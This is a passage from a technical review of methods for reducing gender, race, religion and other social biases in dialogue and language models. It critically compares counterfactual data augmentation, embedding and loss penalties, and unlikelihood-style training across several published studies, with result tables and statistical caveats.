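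| Reddit | Offensive replies (%) | Positive replies (%) | BLEU-1 | BLEU-3 | Distinct-1 (%) | Distinct-2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 21.3 / 27.3 | 0.34 / 0.24 | 11.92 | 0.82 | 0.16 | 0.51 |
| CDA | 38.3 / 52.9 | 0.35 / 0.41 | 11.39 | 0.80 | 0.11 | 0.30 |
| WER | 48.1 / 48.1 | 2.47 / 2.47 | 12.04 | 0.83 | 0.23 | 0.83 |
| Debiased-Chat | 17.4 / 17.8 | 0.75 / 0.77 | 12.79 | 0.94 | 0.34 | 0.92 |

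WER made the models give almost identical replies for the two genders, which equalised their results. On Reddit, the offence rate was 48.057 per cent for both, and on Twitter the two totals differed by 2 replies out of 30,000. The Reddit model is perfectly fair by the test's definition, but it is far more offensive to both men and women than the biased original.

CDA also raised the offence rate on both datasets. It narrowed the gender gap in that rate on Twitter from 4.8 percentage points to 1.3, but widened it on Reddit from 6.0 to 14.6. On Reddit, it also reversed the gender gap in career words. The original model used more of them in replies about men (0.20 per reply, against 0.14 for women), while the CDA model used more in replies about women (0.80, against 0.32 for men).

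Some of the other apparent failures of CDA are too small to matter. The paper reports that the relative gap in career words on Twitter grew to 149 per cent, but the counts were 2 words for one gender and 5 for the other, in 30,000 replies each.

Debiased-Chat had the lowest offence rates and the highest Distinct scores on both datasets. On Reddit, all its BLEU scores were higher than the original model's. On Twitter, BLEU-1 rose, but BLEU-2 fell from 2.11 to 2.01 and BLEU-3 from 1.00 to 0.87, so the claim that Debiased-Chat matches the original model's relevance is only roughly right.

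WER's Distinct scores fell on Twitter, in line with the researchers' warning that WER makes replies less diverse, but rose on Reddit. Both results are possible because Distinct measures variety across all the test replies, while WER removes the difference between two versions of one message. All the Reddit models were very repetitive. If replies average ten words, the original model's Distinct-1 of 0.158 per cent means it used only about 130 different words in 8,289 replies. With so little variety, a single stock phrase that the classifier flags could account for much of a high offence rate.

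### How far to trust the success of Debiased-Chat

On its own test, Debiased-Chat reduced the offence gap from 4.8 percentage points to 0.5 on Twitter and from 6.0 to 0.4 on Reddit. Allowing for sampling error, the true remaining gaps are unlikely to be much above one point.

However, the researchers continued training until the model passed a fairness test that used the same kinds of messages and scores as the final one. They describe no such rule for CDA or WER. Repeated testing also makes the model more likely to pass by chance, since a slightly biased model will sometimes show no significant gap. The researchers call the messages in these repeated tests a validation set in the text but a test set in the algorithm, so it's not clear how separate they were from the final test's messages.

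Even with this advantage, the Twitter model didn't fully pass the final test, because it still gave significantly more positive replies about men (p = 0.008). This is weak evidence of remaining bias, since the paper makes ten such comparisons and a completely fair model would produce at least one p-value this low about 8 per cent of the time. The larger problem is that the gap narrowed because positive replies fell for both men and women, from 12.2 to 3.3 per cent for men and from 4.6 to 2.9 per cent for women.

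Debiased-Chat also had further training with a different optimisation algorithm from the original model's, so the discriminators may not have caused all of the fall in offensive replies.

The separation of gender features was also incomplete. A new linear classifier could identify a sentence's gender from the supposedly neutral semantic features 68 per cent of the time on Twitter and 60 per cent on Reddit. Liu and colleagues call this "just slightly higher than random guess". That understates the Twitter result if the genders were balanced, because 68 per cent is more than a third of the way from chance to perfect accuracy.

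Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, had already found that this kind of training does not remove all the information. They trained small LSTM networks to classify tweets while an opposing classifier was trained to predict the author's race, gender or age from the networks' representations. After training, the opposing classifier did no better than chance, but a new classifier with the same design, trained on the final representations, was right 56 to 63 per cent of the time. For gender, adversarial training had lowered the new classifier's accuracy only from 60.1 to 58.5 per cent. Larger opposing classifiers, stronger penalties and several opposing classifiers at once all helped to some extent, but none removed all the information.

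This leak has two consequences for Debiased-Chat. If harmless gender information remains in the semantic features, discriminator 2 can recognise the gender of a fair reply, and the penalty then discourages that reply. If a stereotype ends up in the gender features, discriminator 1 makes the problem worse, because the loss falls when the stereotype makes the gender easier to recognise. Discriminator 1 and the dialogue model train together, so they can learn any pattern that distinguishes the groups.

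An example in the paper suggests that stereotypes do get through. The message says that a poor boy, or a poor girl, is sick:

| Model | Reply about the boy | Reply about the girl |
|---|---|---|
| Original | I'm sorry to hear that. | She's a good person. |
| CDA | I'm so sorry. I'm so sorry. | I'm so sorry. I'm so sorry. |
| WER | I don't think she is. I just don't think she is. | The same |
| Debiased-Chat | He is a very handsome man. | She is "a beautiful woman", said twice, after a declaration of love |

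Liu and colleagues present the last row as a success because the autoencoder recognised "handsome" and "beautiful" as acceptable gender features. But commenting on a sick girl's beauty is stereotypical and a poor reply. CDA's response is repetitive but more appropriate than either of Debiased-Chat's. This problem wouldn't show up in any of the experiment's scores, and the researchers didn't ask people to rate the replies. One example can't show how common the problem is, but the loss encourages it by requiring replies to have a recognisable gender.

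### Penalising differences in sentiment

A narrower approach is to penalise differences in only one property of the response. *Reducing Sentiment Bias in Language Models via Counterfactual Evaluation* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) does this for sentiment. It found, for example, that the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 wrote more positive continuations about a friend who was a baker than about one who was an accountant.

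To measure the difference, they generate many continuations for each version and score their sentiment from 0 to 1. They then use the Wasserstein distance:

distance = average over all thresholds from 0 to 1 of |share of A's scores above the threshold − share of B's scores above it|

This distance compares the whole range of sentiment scores. A model that writes only neutral text about one group, and equal amounts of praise and abuse about another, would show no difference in average sentiment but a large distance. For the baker and the accountant, the distance was 0.13.

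Generating a thousand continuations at every training step would be too slow, so the penalty uses a forecast. When the model has just read "baker", its internal vectors already contain information about what it is likely to write next. Huang and colleagues train a small classifier to read sentiment from these vectors. They then penalise the difference between the classifier's readings for "baker" and for a substitute such as "accountant":

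total = ordinary loss + λ × (1 − cosine similarity of the two sentiment readings)

They compared this with a blunter penalty on the difference between the internal vectors themselves. These were the results for occupations in a 708-million-parameter model trained on news articles:

| Penalty | Weight λ | Perplexity | Continuations relevant to the prompt | Continuations that mention the occupation |
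|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 17.9 | 17.9% | 9.9% |
| Internal vectors | 1 | 17.6 | 12.8% | 5.6% |
| Internal vectors | 10 | 17.8 | 7.3% | 2.2% |
| Internal vectors | 100 | 18.5 | 5.9% | 1.8% |
| Sentiment | 10 | 17.6 | 14.5% | 6.4% |
| Sentiment | 100 | 17.7 | 10.8% | 4.5% |
| Sentiment | 1,000 | 17.9 | 8.4% | 2.4% |

Both penalties reduced the sentiment gap, usually more at higher weights. At a similar level of fairness, the sentiment penalty kept more of the text relevant. But relevance fell steeply while perplexity barely changed, so checking perplexity alone would have missed the loss of relevance. At a weight of 1,000, the vector penalty produced almost the same text about a new sheriff and a new designer. Like WER, it had reached equality by training the model to ignore the occupation.

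People also rated the sentiment of some continuations. With the sentiment penalty, the distance between the ratings for "designer" and "accountant" fell from 0.333 to 0.056, and the distance between those for Libya and Iceland fell from 0.291 to 0.155. Each figure is based on only 50 sentences per version. Two samples of that size would differ somewhat even with no bias, so the fall to 0.056 is encouraging but imprecise.

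Equal sentiment is only a rough proxy for fair treatment, because a model could write equally positive text about women's looks and men's achievements. It's also not obvious that a model trained on news should write as cheerfully about Libya as about Iceland, since the difference may reflect wars and other events. The experiments used general language models, so the results don't show how the penalty would affect conversation.

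### Penalising examples of bad replies

Unlikelihood training uses examples of what a model shouldn't write. The ordinary loss for each token in a good reply is −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gives that token. The unlikelihood loss for each token in a bad reply is −ln(1 − p). The penalty is 2.30 for an unwanted token with a probability of 0.9, and 0.05 for one with a probability of 0.05.

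Li, Roller and colleagues (2019), in *Don't Say That! Making Inconsistent Dialogue Unlikely with Unlikelihood Training*, applied it to a small dialogue model that Facebook researchers had trained on Reddit. The aim was to reduce repetition, overuse of common words and self-contradiction rather than social bias. For contradictions, they used pairs of statements that people had labelled, such as "I do not like running" followed by "I love running":

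| Measure | Ordinary training | With unlikelihood loss |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity of contradictory replies | 12.5 | 248.9 |
| Perplexity of neutral replies | 36.7 | 39.4 |
| Neutral reply preferred to contradictory one | 18% | 78% |
| Perplexity on ordinary persona chat | 11.4 | 11.9 |

The penalty raised the model's perplexity on contradictions about twentyfold, with little harm to ordinary dialogue. Perplexity on contradictions rose less with full conversations, from 35.9 to 63.5. In a separate test, the penalty and another on copying from the conversation together cut repetition within replies by 89 per cent.

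Another version penalises words that the model uses more often than people do. At its highest weight, it cut the share of very common words from 49 per cent to the human level of 40 per cent, but perplexity rose from 11.4 to 14.4. This version is easy to adapt to social bias by penalising words that the model overuses with one group. In Smith and Williams's BlenderBot study, the loss penalty that outperformed name scrambling on gendered nouns was also a form of unlikelihood training.

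One weakness of the unlikelihood loss is that its push on a token's score is proportional to the token's probability. If a slur has a probability of 0.001, the push is only 0.001. It also doesn't specify what should replace the unwanted token. Adolphs, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *The Cringe Loss*, address both problems by comparing each bad token with an alternative drawn from the model's own top predictions:

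penalty = ln(1 + exp(score of bad token − score of alternative))

If the alternative has a probability of 0.1, the push on the slur is about 0.01, ten times as strong as before. Adolphs and colleagues then have the trained model write new replies, use a classifier to label them good or bad, and train again on the enlarged data. They tested this on a 400-million-parameter BlenderBot with toxic messages. The F1 scores are for replies in ordinary persona chat:

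| Training | Safe replies to toxic messages | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 59.4% | 15.9 |
| Unlikelihood | 86.7% | 16.5 |
| Cringe, one round | 94.5% | 16.5 |
| Cringe, repeated | 99.9% | 16.6 |

The 99.9 per cent figure is probably too high, because the classifier that labelled the new replies for training also scored the final test. Cringe also did better on a second safety classifier, made by a different method. In the paper's three examples, though, the model answers every toxic message with some form of "I'm sorry", twice followed by small talk about hobbies or pets. F1 in ordinary chat doesn't measure whether the model now gives stock replies to difficult messages.

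Unlikelihood and Cringe penalise bad replies one at a time and never compare groups. If a model insults women in 4 per cent of replies and men in 2 per cent, halving both rates leaves women twice as likely to receive an insult. Both methods also need examples labelled as bad, and such labels can be hard to assign. In the savings example at the start of this section, neither reply is clearly bad alone, and the problem appears only when someone compares them.

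### Comparing the replies of a newer chat model

Demir and colleagues tested penalties that do make this comparison. They wrote matched prompts that differ only in gender (female or male) or race (Black or white), and used other AI models to select the ones where the difference shouldn't affect the answer. They then trained the model to write replies that get high scores from a reward model, a separate network that rates the quality of responses.

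One penalty, Response Matching, compares the model's next-token probabilities under the two prompts at every position in a reply, much like Lan and colleagues' penalty on Llama 2. It did well on tests where the model picked an answer, but much less well when judges assessed free-form replies. The savings advice came from a model trained this way. In another example, the model described a male change-management executive's job in general terms, but gave the female executive special responsibility for gender inclusion and praised women's empathy.

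The two sets of next-token probabilities for that example differed by only 0.007 on average, out of a maximum of 0.69. The average can be this small because complete disagreement at one position in a 300-token reply adds only about 0.002 to it. Yet a different choice at that one position, such as starting a sentence about gender, can change the rest of the reply. The penalty compares predictions after the same earlier words, so it doesn't directly measure how much two separately written replies differ.

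Another penalty compares the quality scores of complete replies. The obvious method is to penalise the gap between the average scores for the two prompts, but the reward model is itself biased. When Demir and colleagues scored identical replies under both versions of a prompt, the version with a white user or subject got the higher score in 69 per cent of race comparisons, and the male version in 74 per cent of gender comparisons. They therefore take the replies written for the male prompt, swap the gender words, and score them under the female prompt alongside the replies written for it:

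penalty = ½ × (average score of replies written for her − average score of his replies, reworded for her)²

A second term does the same under the male prompt. If her replies average 5.0 and his reworded replies average 5.6, this part of the penalty is 0.18. The training discourages the model from giving her worse advice than it would give him, but allows harmless differences in wording.

This penalty got the best ratings for free-form replies and kept most of the gain in quality. The ratings are noisy, since the three AI judges agreed only modestly after allowing for chance (a weighted kappa of 0.26, where 1 is perfect agreement). A single quality score can also hide differences in content, because a warm but vague reply may score the same as a blunt but detailed one.

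None of the penalties prevented bias from growing during this training. The starting model, fine-tuned on 10,000 prompts that didn't mention people, treated the groups most alike but was unhelpful. When the researchers also trained on prompts where gender or race is relevant, the best penalty still improved free-form replies, but the model's yes-or-no decisions about people were as biased as they were without the penalty. Part of the pressure towards bias comes from the reward model, so *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026) places fairness constraints on that model.

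## Side-by-side tests of how much bias each approach removes

The second half of *Does Gender Matter?* (2020) reports one of the first direct comparisons in a dialogue model. Liu and colleagues trained three versions of their three-layer Twitter model: one on the original exchanges, one on the exchanges enlarged by CDA, and one on the original exchanges with WER, which penalizes the distance between the embeddings of paired words. They then ran the parallel-message tests for gender and dialect on all three.

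The table gives the gaps in percentage points. A positive number means a higher rate for messages with female words or, in the dialect test, for messages with African American English words.

| Gap in | Original | CDA | WER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive replies, gender | +3.34 | +1.53 | 0 |
| Positive replies, gender | −0.09 | −0.19 | 0 |
| Negative replies, gender | +0.44 | −0.01 | 0 |
| Offensive replies, dialect | +1.02 | −0.18 | +0.04 |
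| Positive replies, dialect | −0.45 | +0.02 | +0.01 |
| Negative replies, dialect | +0.07 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

WER removed every gender gap because the model could no longer distinguish "he" from "she". It left tiny gaps in the dialect test, perhaps because some entries in the dialect word list pair a phrase with a single word ("very good" with "supafly"), and a phrase has no single embedding to match with the word's.

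CDA removed every significant dialect gap but only about half of the gender gap in offensive replies. The remaining gap of 1.53 points is about twelve times the standard error. Liu and colleagues write that the differences are no longer statistically significant, but CDA's gender gaps in offensive and positive replies still are. The gap in positive replies doubled, although a change that small could be chance.

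Part of CDA's remaining offence gap may come from the classifier that scored the replies. CDA trains the model to give the same reply about a woman as about a man, with the gender words swapped. A classifier can rate an insult containing "she" differently from the same insult containing "he". WER avoids this problem because its replies in the two cases are identical.

Some of the equality came from changes that affected replies to every group. Under CDA, replies contained about 90 per cent fewer family words, which left little room for differences between groups. In the dialect test, the rate of negative replies to standard English rose from 0.39 to 0.63 per cent, which brought it level with the rate for African American English.

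The tests also used the word lists that both methods had trained on, so they can't show how either model treats a woman whom the message identifies only by name. CDA's result also changed in the later Debiased-Chat experiment, where CDA again narrowed the offence gap on Twitter but widened it on Reddit.

### Three penalties and CDA on DialoGPT

In 2021, Barikeri and colleagues compared CDA with three penalties, LMD, ADD and HD, on the 117-million-parameter DialoGPT. They made a separate debiased version for each combination of method and bias type, covering five types of bias, and tested each version with the perplexity comparison on held-out phrases and their swapped copies.

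The original model had two statistically significant biases, against Jews and against Muslims, both relative to Christians. HD and CDA made both non-significant. LMD did this only for the bias against Muslims and ADD only for the bias against Jews, though each also reduced the other bias. The researchers didn't test whether one method's reduction was larger than another's, so the evidence favoring HD and CDA is weaker than it seems.

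The penalties had an advantage because the researchers tried 54 combinations of settings for them, including the penalty weights, and describe no such search for CDA. However, CDA's added copies gave the model twice as many phrases to train on.

The original model had no significant bias on race, gender or sexual orientation, and all four methods tended to bias it against the dominant group. In a few cases this new bias was significant. The debiased models associated "criminal" with "caucasian", "nurse" with "father" and "sinful" with "heterosexual". A developer who applied any of these methods without first measuring the bias could have made the model less fair.

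### The same methods on two Chinese models

Zhao and colleagues repeated the comparison in *CHBias* (2023) with CDial-GPT (104 million parameters) and EVA2.0 (300 million). Besides gender and sexual orientation, they covered age (old and young people) and appearance (for example, fat and thin people). They collected posts from Weibo, a Chinese social media platform, and kept those that all three annotators judged biased. Each type of bias had 800 posts for training and 200 for testing. They added CADA, which swaps the attribute terms, and called ordinary CDA "CTDA".

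A fair model should have a t-value near zero, and a value beyond about ±1.97 is significant:

| Model and method | Gender | Orientation | Age | Appearance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDial-GPT, original | −2.51 | 4.28 | 2.74 | −0.94 |
| LMD | −0.93 | 1.31 | −2.39 | 0.40 |
| ADD | 0.17 | −0.54 | 0.50 | 0.03 |
| HD | −2.12 | −6.10 | −0.63 | 1.27 |
| CADA | −1.74 | 0.65 | −0.43 | −0.55 |
| CTDA | −0.22 | 0.11 | −0.25 | 0.05 |
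| EVA2.0, original | 1.48 | 3.04 | −2.30 | 3.28 |
| LMD | −0.89 | 1.09 | −0.18 | 2.55 |
| ADD | −0.54 | 0.77 | −1.20 | 1.43 |
| HD | 1.21 | 0.27 | 0.40 | −2.59 |
| CADA | 0.89 | 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| CTDA | 0.37 | −0.79 | −0.17 | 0.28 |

The original models had six significant biases between them. ADD, CADA and CTDA made all six non-significant, while LMD did so for four and HD for three. HD was one of the two best methods on DialoGPT but the worst here. On orientation bias in CDial-GPT, it moved the t-value from 4.28 to −6.10, so the model then had a larger bias in the opposite direction. CTDA moved the same value to 0.11.

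ADD, a penalty, did about as well as the two kinds of swapped data, so the results don't divide neatly into penalties and data methods. CTDA's scores are on average the closest to zero, and they are closer than expected. If eight perfectly fair models were each tested independently in this way, all eight t-values would fall within ±0.79 only about 1 per cent of the time. One possible reason is that the test treated matched posts as unrelated, which would make every t-value too small.

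As a rough check, three graduate students judged whether each model's replies to a sample of 100 test posts about the disadvantaged groups, 25 for each type of bias, were biased. When CDial-GPT was debiased for orientation, its share of biased replies rose from 21 to 27 per cent under HD and fell from 21 to 19 per cent under CTDA. If each version answered all 100 posts, as the single baseline figure for each model suggests, these changes amount to six more biased replies and two fewer. No single change in the ratings, including these two, is statistically significant if the samples are treated as independent.

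Averaging the four debiased versions of each model makes the ratings somewhat more informative:

| Share of biased replies | CDial-GPT | EVA2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 21.0% | 16.0% |
| LMD | 18.8% | 13.8% |
| ADD | 16.8% | 11.8% |
| HD | 20.8% | 14.5% |
| CADA | 17.8% | 11.3% |
| CTDA | 15.8% | 11.5% |

The order is similar to that of the t-values, with ADD close to the data methods and HD last. The two measures agree less closely in individual cases. For orientation bias in CDial-GPT, LMD had the fewest biased replies, at 18 per cent, although three other methods had t-values closer to zero.

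Zhao and colleagues suggest that HD's overcorrection caused the rise to 27 per cent. But if HD had turned a bias against gay people into one against straight people, replies to posts about gay people should have become less biased. The paper doesn't say which direction of bias a positive t indicates. If it follows the convention of the Reddit study, the original model's t of 4.28 was a bias against straight people, and HD replaced it with a bias against gay people. This fits the ratings better, although a rise of six replies could also be chance.

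### Several groups at once

In 2024, Zhao and colleagues again used the 117-million-parameter DialoGPT, this time to test versions of LMD, ADD, CADA and CTDA adapted to handle three or four groups together. They trained on between 960 and 1,213 Reddit phrases for each type of bias. Models trained with the penalties made six passes over the data. The table gives the F-statistics and the value F must reach for significance at the 5 per cent level. The last column gives the number of significant differences in separate t-tests on all 21 pairs of groups.

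| Method | Race | Religion | Age | Gender | Orientation | Significant pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needed for significance | 2.6 | 2.6 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | |
| Original | 1.65 | 1.91 | 0.82 | 2.46 | 1.91 | 6 |
| LMD | 0.83 | 2.04 | 0.78 | 0.08 | 0.40 | 10 |
| ADD | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.02 | 0.72 | 3 |
| CADA | 0.31 | 2.97 | 1.31 | 0.41 | 0.46 | 3 |
| CTDA | 0.35 | 0.94 | 0.46 | 1.19 | 1.15 | 3 |

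None of the original model's F-statistics is significant, so a fall in F can't show that a method removed an established bias. The only significant value in the table is CADA's 2.97 for religion, which is higher than before debiasing. With 20 results for debiased models, one significant result by chance would be unsurprising. Still, CADA's result contradicts the researchers' statement that it worked well for religion.

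The pairwise tests are more informative. In the original model, they showed significant differences between Hindus and both Buddhists and Christians, between transgender people and both women and men, and between Asians and both Black and white people. LMD increased the number of significant pairs from six to ten, even though it lowered four of the five F-statistics. For example, the t-value between women and men rose from 0.91 to 3.39, while F for gender fell almost to zero. The two tests can give such different results because F does not account for which sentences match.

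ADD and the two data methods each reduced the count to three, while a perfectly fair model would have about one by chance. But ADD also created two large differences. Before ADD, gay people differed little from straight people (t = −1.37) or bisexual people (t = 1.39). Afterward, the t-values were −4.48 and 4.31.

This study is also a partial check on the Reddit results from 2021, because it used the same model and kind of test. It found no significant difference between Jews and Christians in the original DialoGPT (t = −1.38), whereas Barikeri and colleagues had found one. The two teams used different phrases, and a bias that appears with one set of a few hundred phrases may not appear with another. The debiasing results themselves do not seem to have been independently replicated.

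### Groups missing from the training data

A word list can't name every group, so it matters whether debiasing for some groups helps or harms others. Zhao and colleagues held out Native Hawaiians, American Indians, Muslims, atheists and asexual people. They trained one version of each method on two groups, such as Black and white people, and another on three or four. They calculated F across all the groups and, when two groups were held out, t between those two.

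| Training | Race: F | Religion: F | Orientation: F | Race: held-out t | Religion: held-out t |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.54 | 4.28 | 0.83 | 1.68 | −4.09 |
| LMD, two groups | 9.20 | 5.06 | 9.06 | 9.62 | −5.42 |
| LMD, more groups | 3.24 | 3.17 | 0.39 | 0.22 | −4.24 |
| ADD, two groups | 4.61 | 3.91 | 4.29 | 0.53 | −4.17 |
| ADD, more groups | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.75 | −1.00 | −1.03 |
| CTDA, two groups | 2.21 | 3.44 | 0.78 | 1.56 | −2.70 |
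| CTDA, more groups | 1.02 | 1.41 | 0.43 | −0.85 | −2.02 |

With six groups, F must reach about 2.2 to be significant, so here the original model did have significant biases for race and religion. The approaches differed most clearly after training on two groups. LMD doubled F for race, from 4.54 to 9.20, while CTDA halved it to 2.21. LMD and ADD also produced a significant orientation bias, which the original model did not have.

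Zhao and colleagues explain that LMD gives two groups the same probability, which may increase the differences between others. This explanation is plausible but incomplete, since CTDA also trained on only two groups. LMD's worst result was for the two held-out racial groups, where t rose from 1.68 to 9.62. LMD's word lists may partly explain this result. They include "American" as a term for white people and "African American" as one for Black people, so a penalty that changes the probability of "American" could also affect "American Indian" but not "Native Hawaiian".

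Training on more groups lowered F for all three methods and all three types of bias. But F covers every group, including those used in training, so it favours the models trained on more of them. For race, four of the six groups were held out when models were trained on two groups, and only two when they were trained on more. The t-values between held-out groups are a fairer test of transfer. For religion, ADD brought the t-value between Muslims and atheists from −4.09 to −1.03, and CTDA brought it to −2.02. LMD left it at −4.24, so adding groups to the LMD penalty fixed the damage from training on two groups but didn't help the held-out religious groups.

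### Later tests on larger models

Newer comparisons use models up to 600 times the size of DialoGPT, but most don't test ordinary conversation. In *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared CDA with BiasEdit, which uses a debiasing loss to edit some of a model's parameters. For CDA, they trained on ready-made anti-stereotypical sentences from StereoSet instead of swapping words. They also tested their own method, BiasUnlearn, which combines the two approaches by training on anti-stereotypical sentences and adding a loss that makes stereotypical ones less likely.

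The table gives the stereotype scores on StereoSet, where 50 is ideal:

| Model | Original | CDA | BiasEdit | BiasUnlearn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 355 million | 62.7 | 54.3 | 53.9 | 50.8 |
| GPT-2, 774 million | 64.3 | 52.6 | 54.2 | 50.6 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 65.2 | 47.6 | 45.9 | 49.9 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 67.7 | 55.2 | 45.2 | 51.7 |

CDA scored closer to 50 than BiasEdit on two of the four models, and BiasEdit scored closer on the other two. Even on Llama 3 alone, BiasEdit scored closer for gender (44.7, against 69.1 for CDA), but CDA scored closer for professions (50.4, against 40.3 for BiasEdit).

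BiasUnlearn had the best overall score on every model. Unlike the other methods, it checks its score on a development set during training and reverses the training whenever the score for a type of bias falls below 50. The researchers used StereoSet's development set as their final test, so the method may have been adjusting to the test questions. Its scores on CrowS-Pairs, a separate set of sentence pairs, are stronger evidence, and they were also mostly close to 50.

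The measured effect of CDA also depended heavily on the test. CDA barely reduced Llama 3's gender bias on StereoSet, where the model trained with it still preferred the stereotype 69.1 per cent of the time, but reversed the bias on CrowS-Pairs, where the figure was 40.1 per cent.

In *BiasFreeBench*, Xu, He and colleagues (2025) scored the answers of chat models, mostly with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Some questions describe two people and ask, for instance, which one is productive, without giving enough information to decide. Fine-tuning on anti-stereotypical responses, a form of data debiasing, hardly changed three models' scores on these questions and lowered three others' by 3 to 10 percentage points. In five-turn conversations, the same training increased the share of unbiased final replies by 2 to 7 points for five of the six models and lowered it for the sixth.

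The scoring of the two-person questions can hide overcorrection, because an answer counts as unbiased if the model declines to choose or picks the person the stereotype doesn't favour. A model that always picked against the stereotype would score 100 per cent, and one that guessed at random would score about 50. Five of the six models scored between 44 and 54 per cent before training, so it isn't clear that they had much bias to remove.

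*Debias It Yourself* (Raj, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger comparison that covers models with 8, 27 and 70 billion parameters and eleven earlier debiasing methods. The researchers used language models to generate stereotyped statements, each with a step-by-step response that questions the stereotype and ends with a fairer view. Fine-tuning on 500 of these examples reduced bias only modestly and inconsistently. Asking the model to revise its own answers by the same steps worked much better, with or without the fine-tuning. BiasEdit was among the strongest earlier methods.

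Both teams also found some transfer between types of bias. Raj and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama on gender examples alone and reduced its other biases by up to 14.8 per cent. Xu and colleagues found that fine-tuning on good responses transferred best when the examples covered every type of bias. Training that also used bad responses as a contrast did nearly as well with gender examples alone.

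None of these three comparisons tests CDA against a penalty in a large chat model's conversations. Raj and colleagues didn't evaluate dialogue, and Liu and colleagues compared CDA with BiasEdit only on sentence tests of models without chat training. The small-model experiments remain the most direct evidence on dialogue.

### Why debiasing can reverse a bias

Both methods can overcorrect, even though a penalty should stop changing the model once two groups are equal and CDA adds exactly as many swapped phrases as there were originals. A high penalty weight is one cause of overcorrection with penalties, because it can make each training step overshoot equality.

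CDA's word pairs can also be lopsided. The Reddit study paired "gay", "gays", "lesbian" and "lesbians" all with "straight". Suppose each of those four words appears in ten training phrases. CDA then adds 40 copies that use "straight" instead. A model that learns these frequencies gives "straight" a probability of 0.5 in such phrases and "gay" only 0.125, so insults about straight people score as more likely in the test. This explanation is an inference from the word lists, and it can't account for the reversals for gender, where each word had one partner.

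In other cases, training may reveal a difference that was already there. The perplexity test combines the probability of the group's name with the probability of the words around it. Suppose that, compared with the swapped copy, the minority group's name lowers a sentence's total loss by 0.4, while the insult that follows raises it by 0.3. The test measures only the net difference of 0.1, in the stereotypical direction. If LMD makes the names equally probable, the 0.3 remains, and the bias appears to have reversed even though the probability of the insult after each name hasn't changed.

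Liu and colleagues trained Llama 3 on pairs of preferred and rejected sentences. Because this training rewards only anti-stereotypical text, the model's stereotype score kept falling and would drop below 50 unless they stopped training at the right moment. Fine-tuning on equal numbers of stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences rarely pushed the score below 50, but it reduced the bias less.

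A bias penalty can help because it makes equality the target. *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (2025) compares models trained to forget stereotypes with and without a penalty on the gap between groups. Without the penalty, Phi-3 and Gemma-2 often developed the opposite bias, while Llama-3.1 hardly changed.

### Why the ranking of methods keeps changing

Before debiasing, CDial-GPT and EVA2.0 had t-values of opposite sign for both gender and age, so a method that tends to push the t-value in one direction would reduce bias in one model and increase it in the other.

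The strength of a penalty also varies with the type of bias. ADD sums its penalty over all word pairs, and the Reddit study had 16 pairs for gender but only four for Jews and Christians. At the same penalty weight, ADD could therefore be four times as strong for gender. LMD averages over the pairs, so it doesn't have this problem. A search over penalty weights can compensate, but only if it uses a good measure of bias.

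Many of the differences in rank are also too small to be meaningful. For age bias in EVA2.0, CTDA came first with a t-value of −0.17 and LMD second with −0.18. The *CHBias* paper says that rankings depend on the model, citing worse results for CTDA than for HD and LMD on EVA2.0 for orientation and age. But in its table, only HD beats CTDA, and only for orientation, with an absolute t-value of 0.27 against CTDA's 0.79. Even a perfectly fair model would get a t-value beyond ±0.67 half the time. To rank methods this close together, researchers would need to train each one several times and test the difference between them directly.

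## What each approach costs in dialogue quality

Some results from the three studies show clear losses in performance after debiasing, and others come from tests that could hardly have detected a loss. Even so, Barikeri and colleagues write that none of their four methods seems to diminish DialoGPT's abilities in dialogue tasks, and the two later studies by Zhao and colleagues also conclude that debiasing preserves performance.

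### Perplexity and replies in DialoGPT

In 2021, Barikeri and colleagues tested their debiased 117-million-parameter models on 6,000 ordinary Reddit exchanges. They report that LMD "drastically" increased perplexity, though they show the rise only in a chart. Yet LMD's BLEU-4 scores for generated replies stayed close to the original model's 1.58, at 1.62 in the model debiased for Jews and Christians, 1.54 for race and 1.64 for sexual orientation. CDA scored 1.50, 1.53 and 1.57 in the same three cases. Distinct-2 stayed between 33.3 and 33.7 per cent for every method.

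The timing of the tests probably explains much of the difference. The researchers measured perplexity immediately after debiasing, but they measured BLEU after training each model on the reply-writing task's data, which also comes from Reddit. That training could have repaired the damage from debiasing. A developer who releases a model immediately after debiasing would be releasing the version with higher perplexity.

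Higher perplexity doesn't always mean worse replies. If training multiplied all of a model's raw word scores by the same factor, perplexity could rise while the most probable word stayed the same at every position. A program that always picks that word would then write the same replies. To find out what LMD did, the researchers would have needed to test replies written before the extra training.

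### Three collapses in state tracking

The other task was dialogue state tracking. For each possible detail, such as a cheap price range, the model answers yes or no to whether the user has asked for it. Most debiased models scored about as well as the original, but three did far worse. Two are from the 2021 study, and the third is from the 2024 study in which Zhao and colleagues debiased the same DialoGPT for several groups at once:

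| Model | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Original, 2021 | 94.1% | 94.4 |
| LMD for race, 2021 | 52.4% | 68.7 |
| ADD for gender, 2021 | 53.1% | 68.8 |
| Original, 2024 | 94.7% | 94.6 |
| ADD for age, 2024 | 52.4% | 68.8 |

An F1 of 68.8 sounds like a model that has lost some of its ability, but a program that answers "yes" to everything would get the same score. F1 combines precision, the share of "yes" answers that are right, with recall, the share of true cases found:

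F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A program that always answers "yes" finds every true case, so its recall is 1. Its precision is the share of cases where "yes" is right, which is also its accuracy. With the 2024 accuracy of 0.5242:

F1 = 2 × 0.5242 / 1.5242 ≈ 0.688

This matches the reported 68.79 to within rounding. The two models from 2021 show nearly the same pattern. Their accuracy and F1 imply that they correctly answered "no" in only about 0.2 and 1.5 per cent of all cases, although "no" was the right answer nearly half the time.

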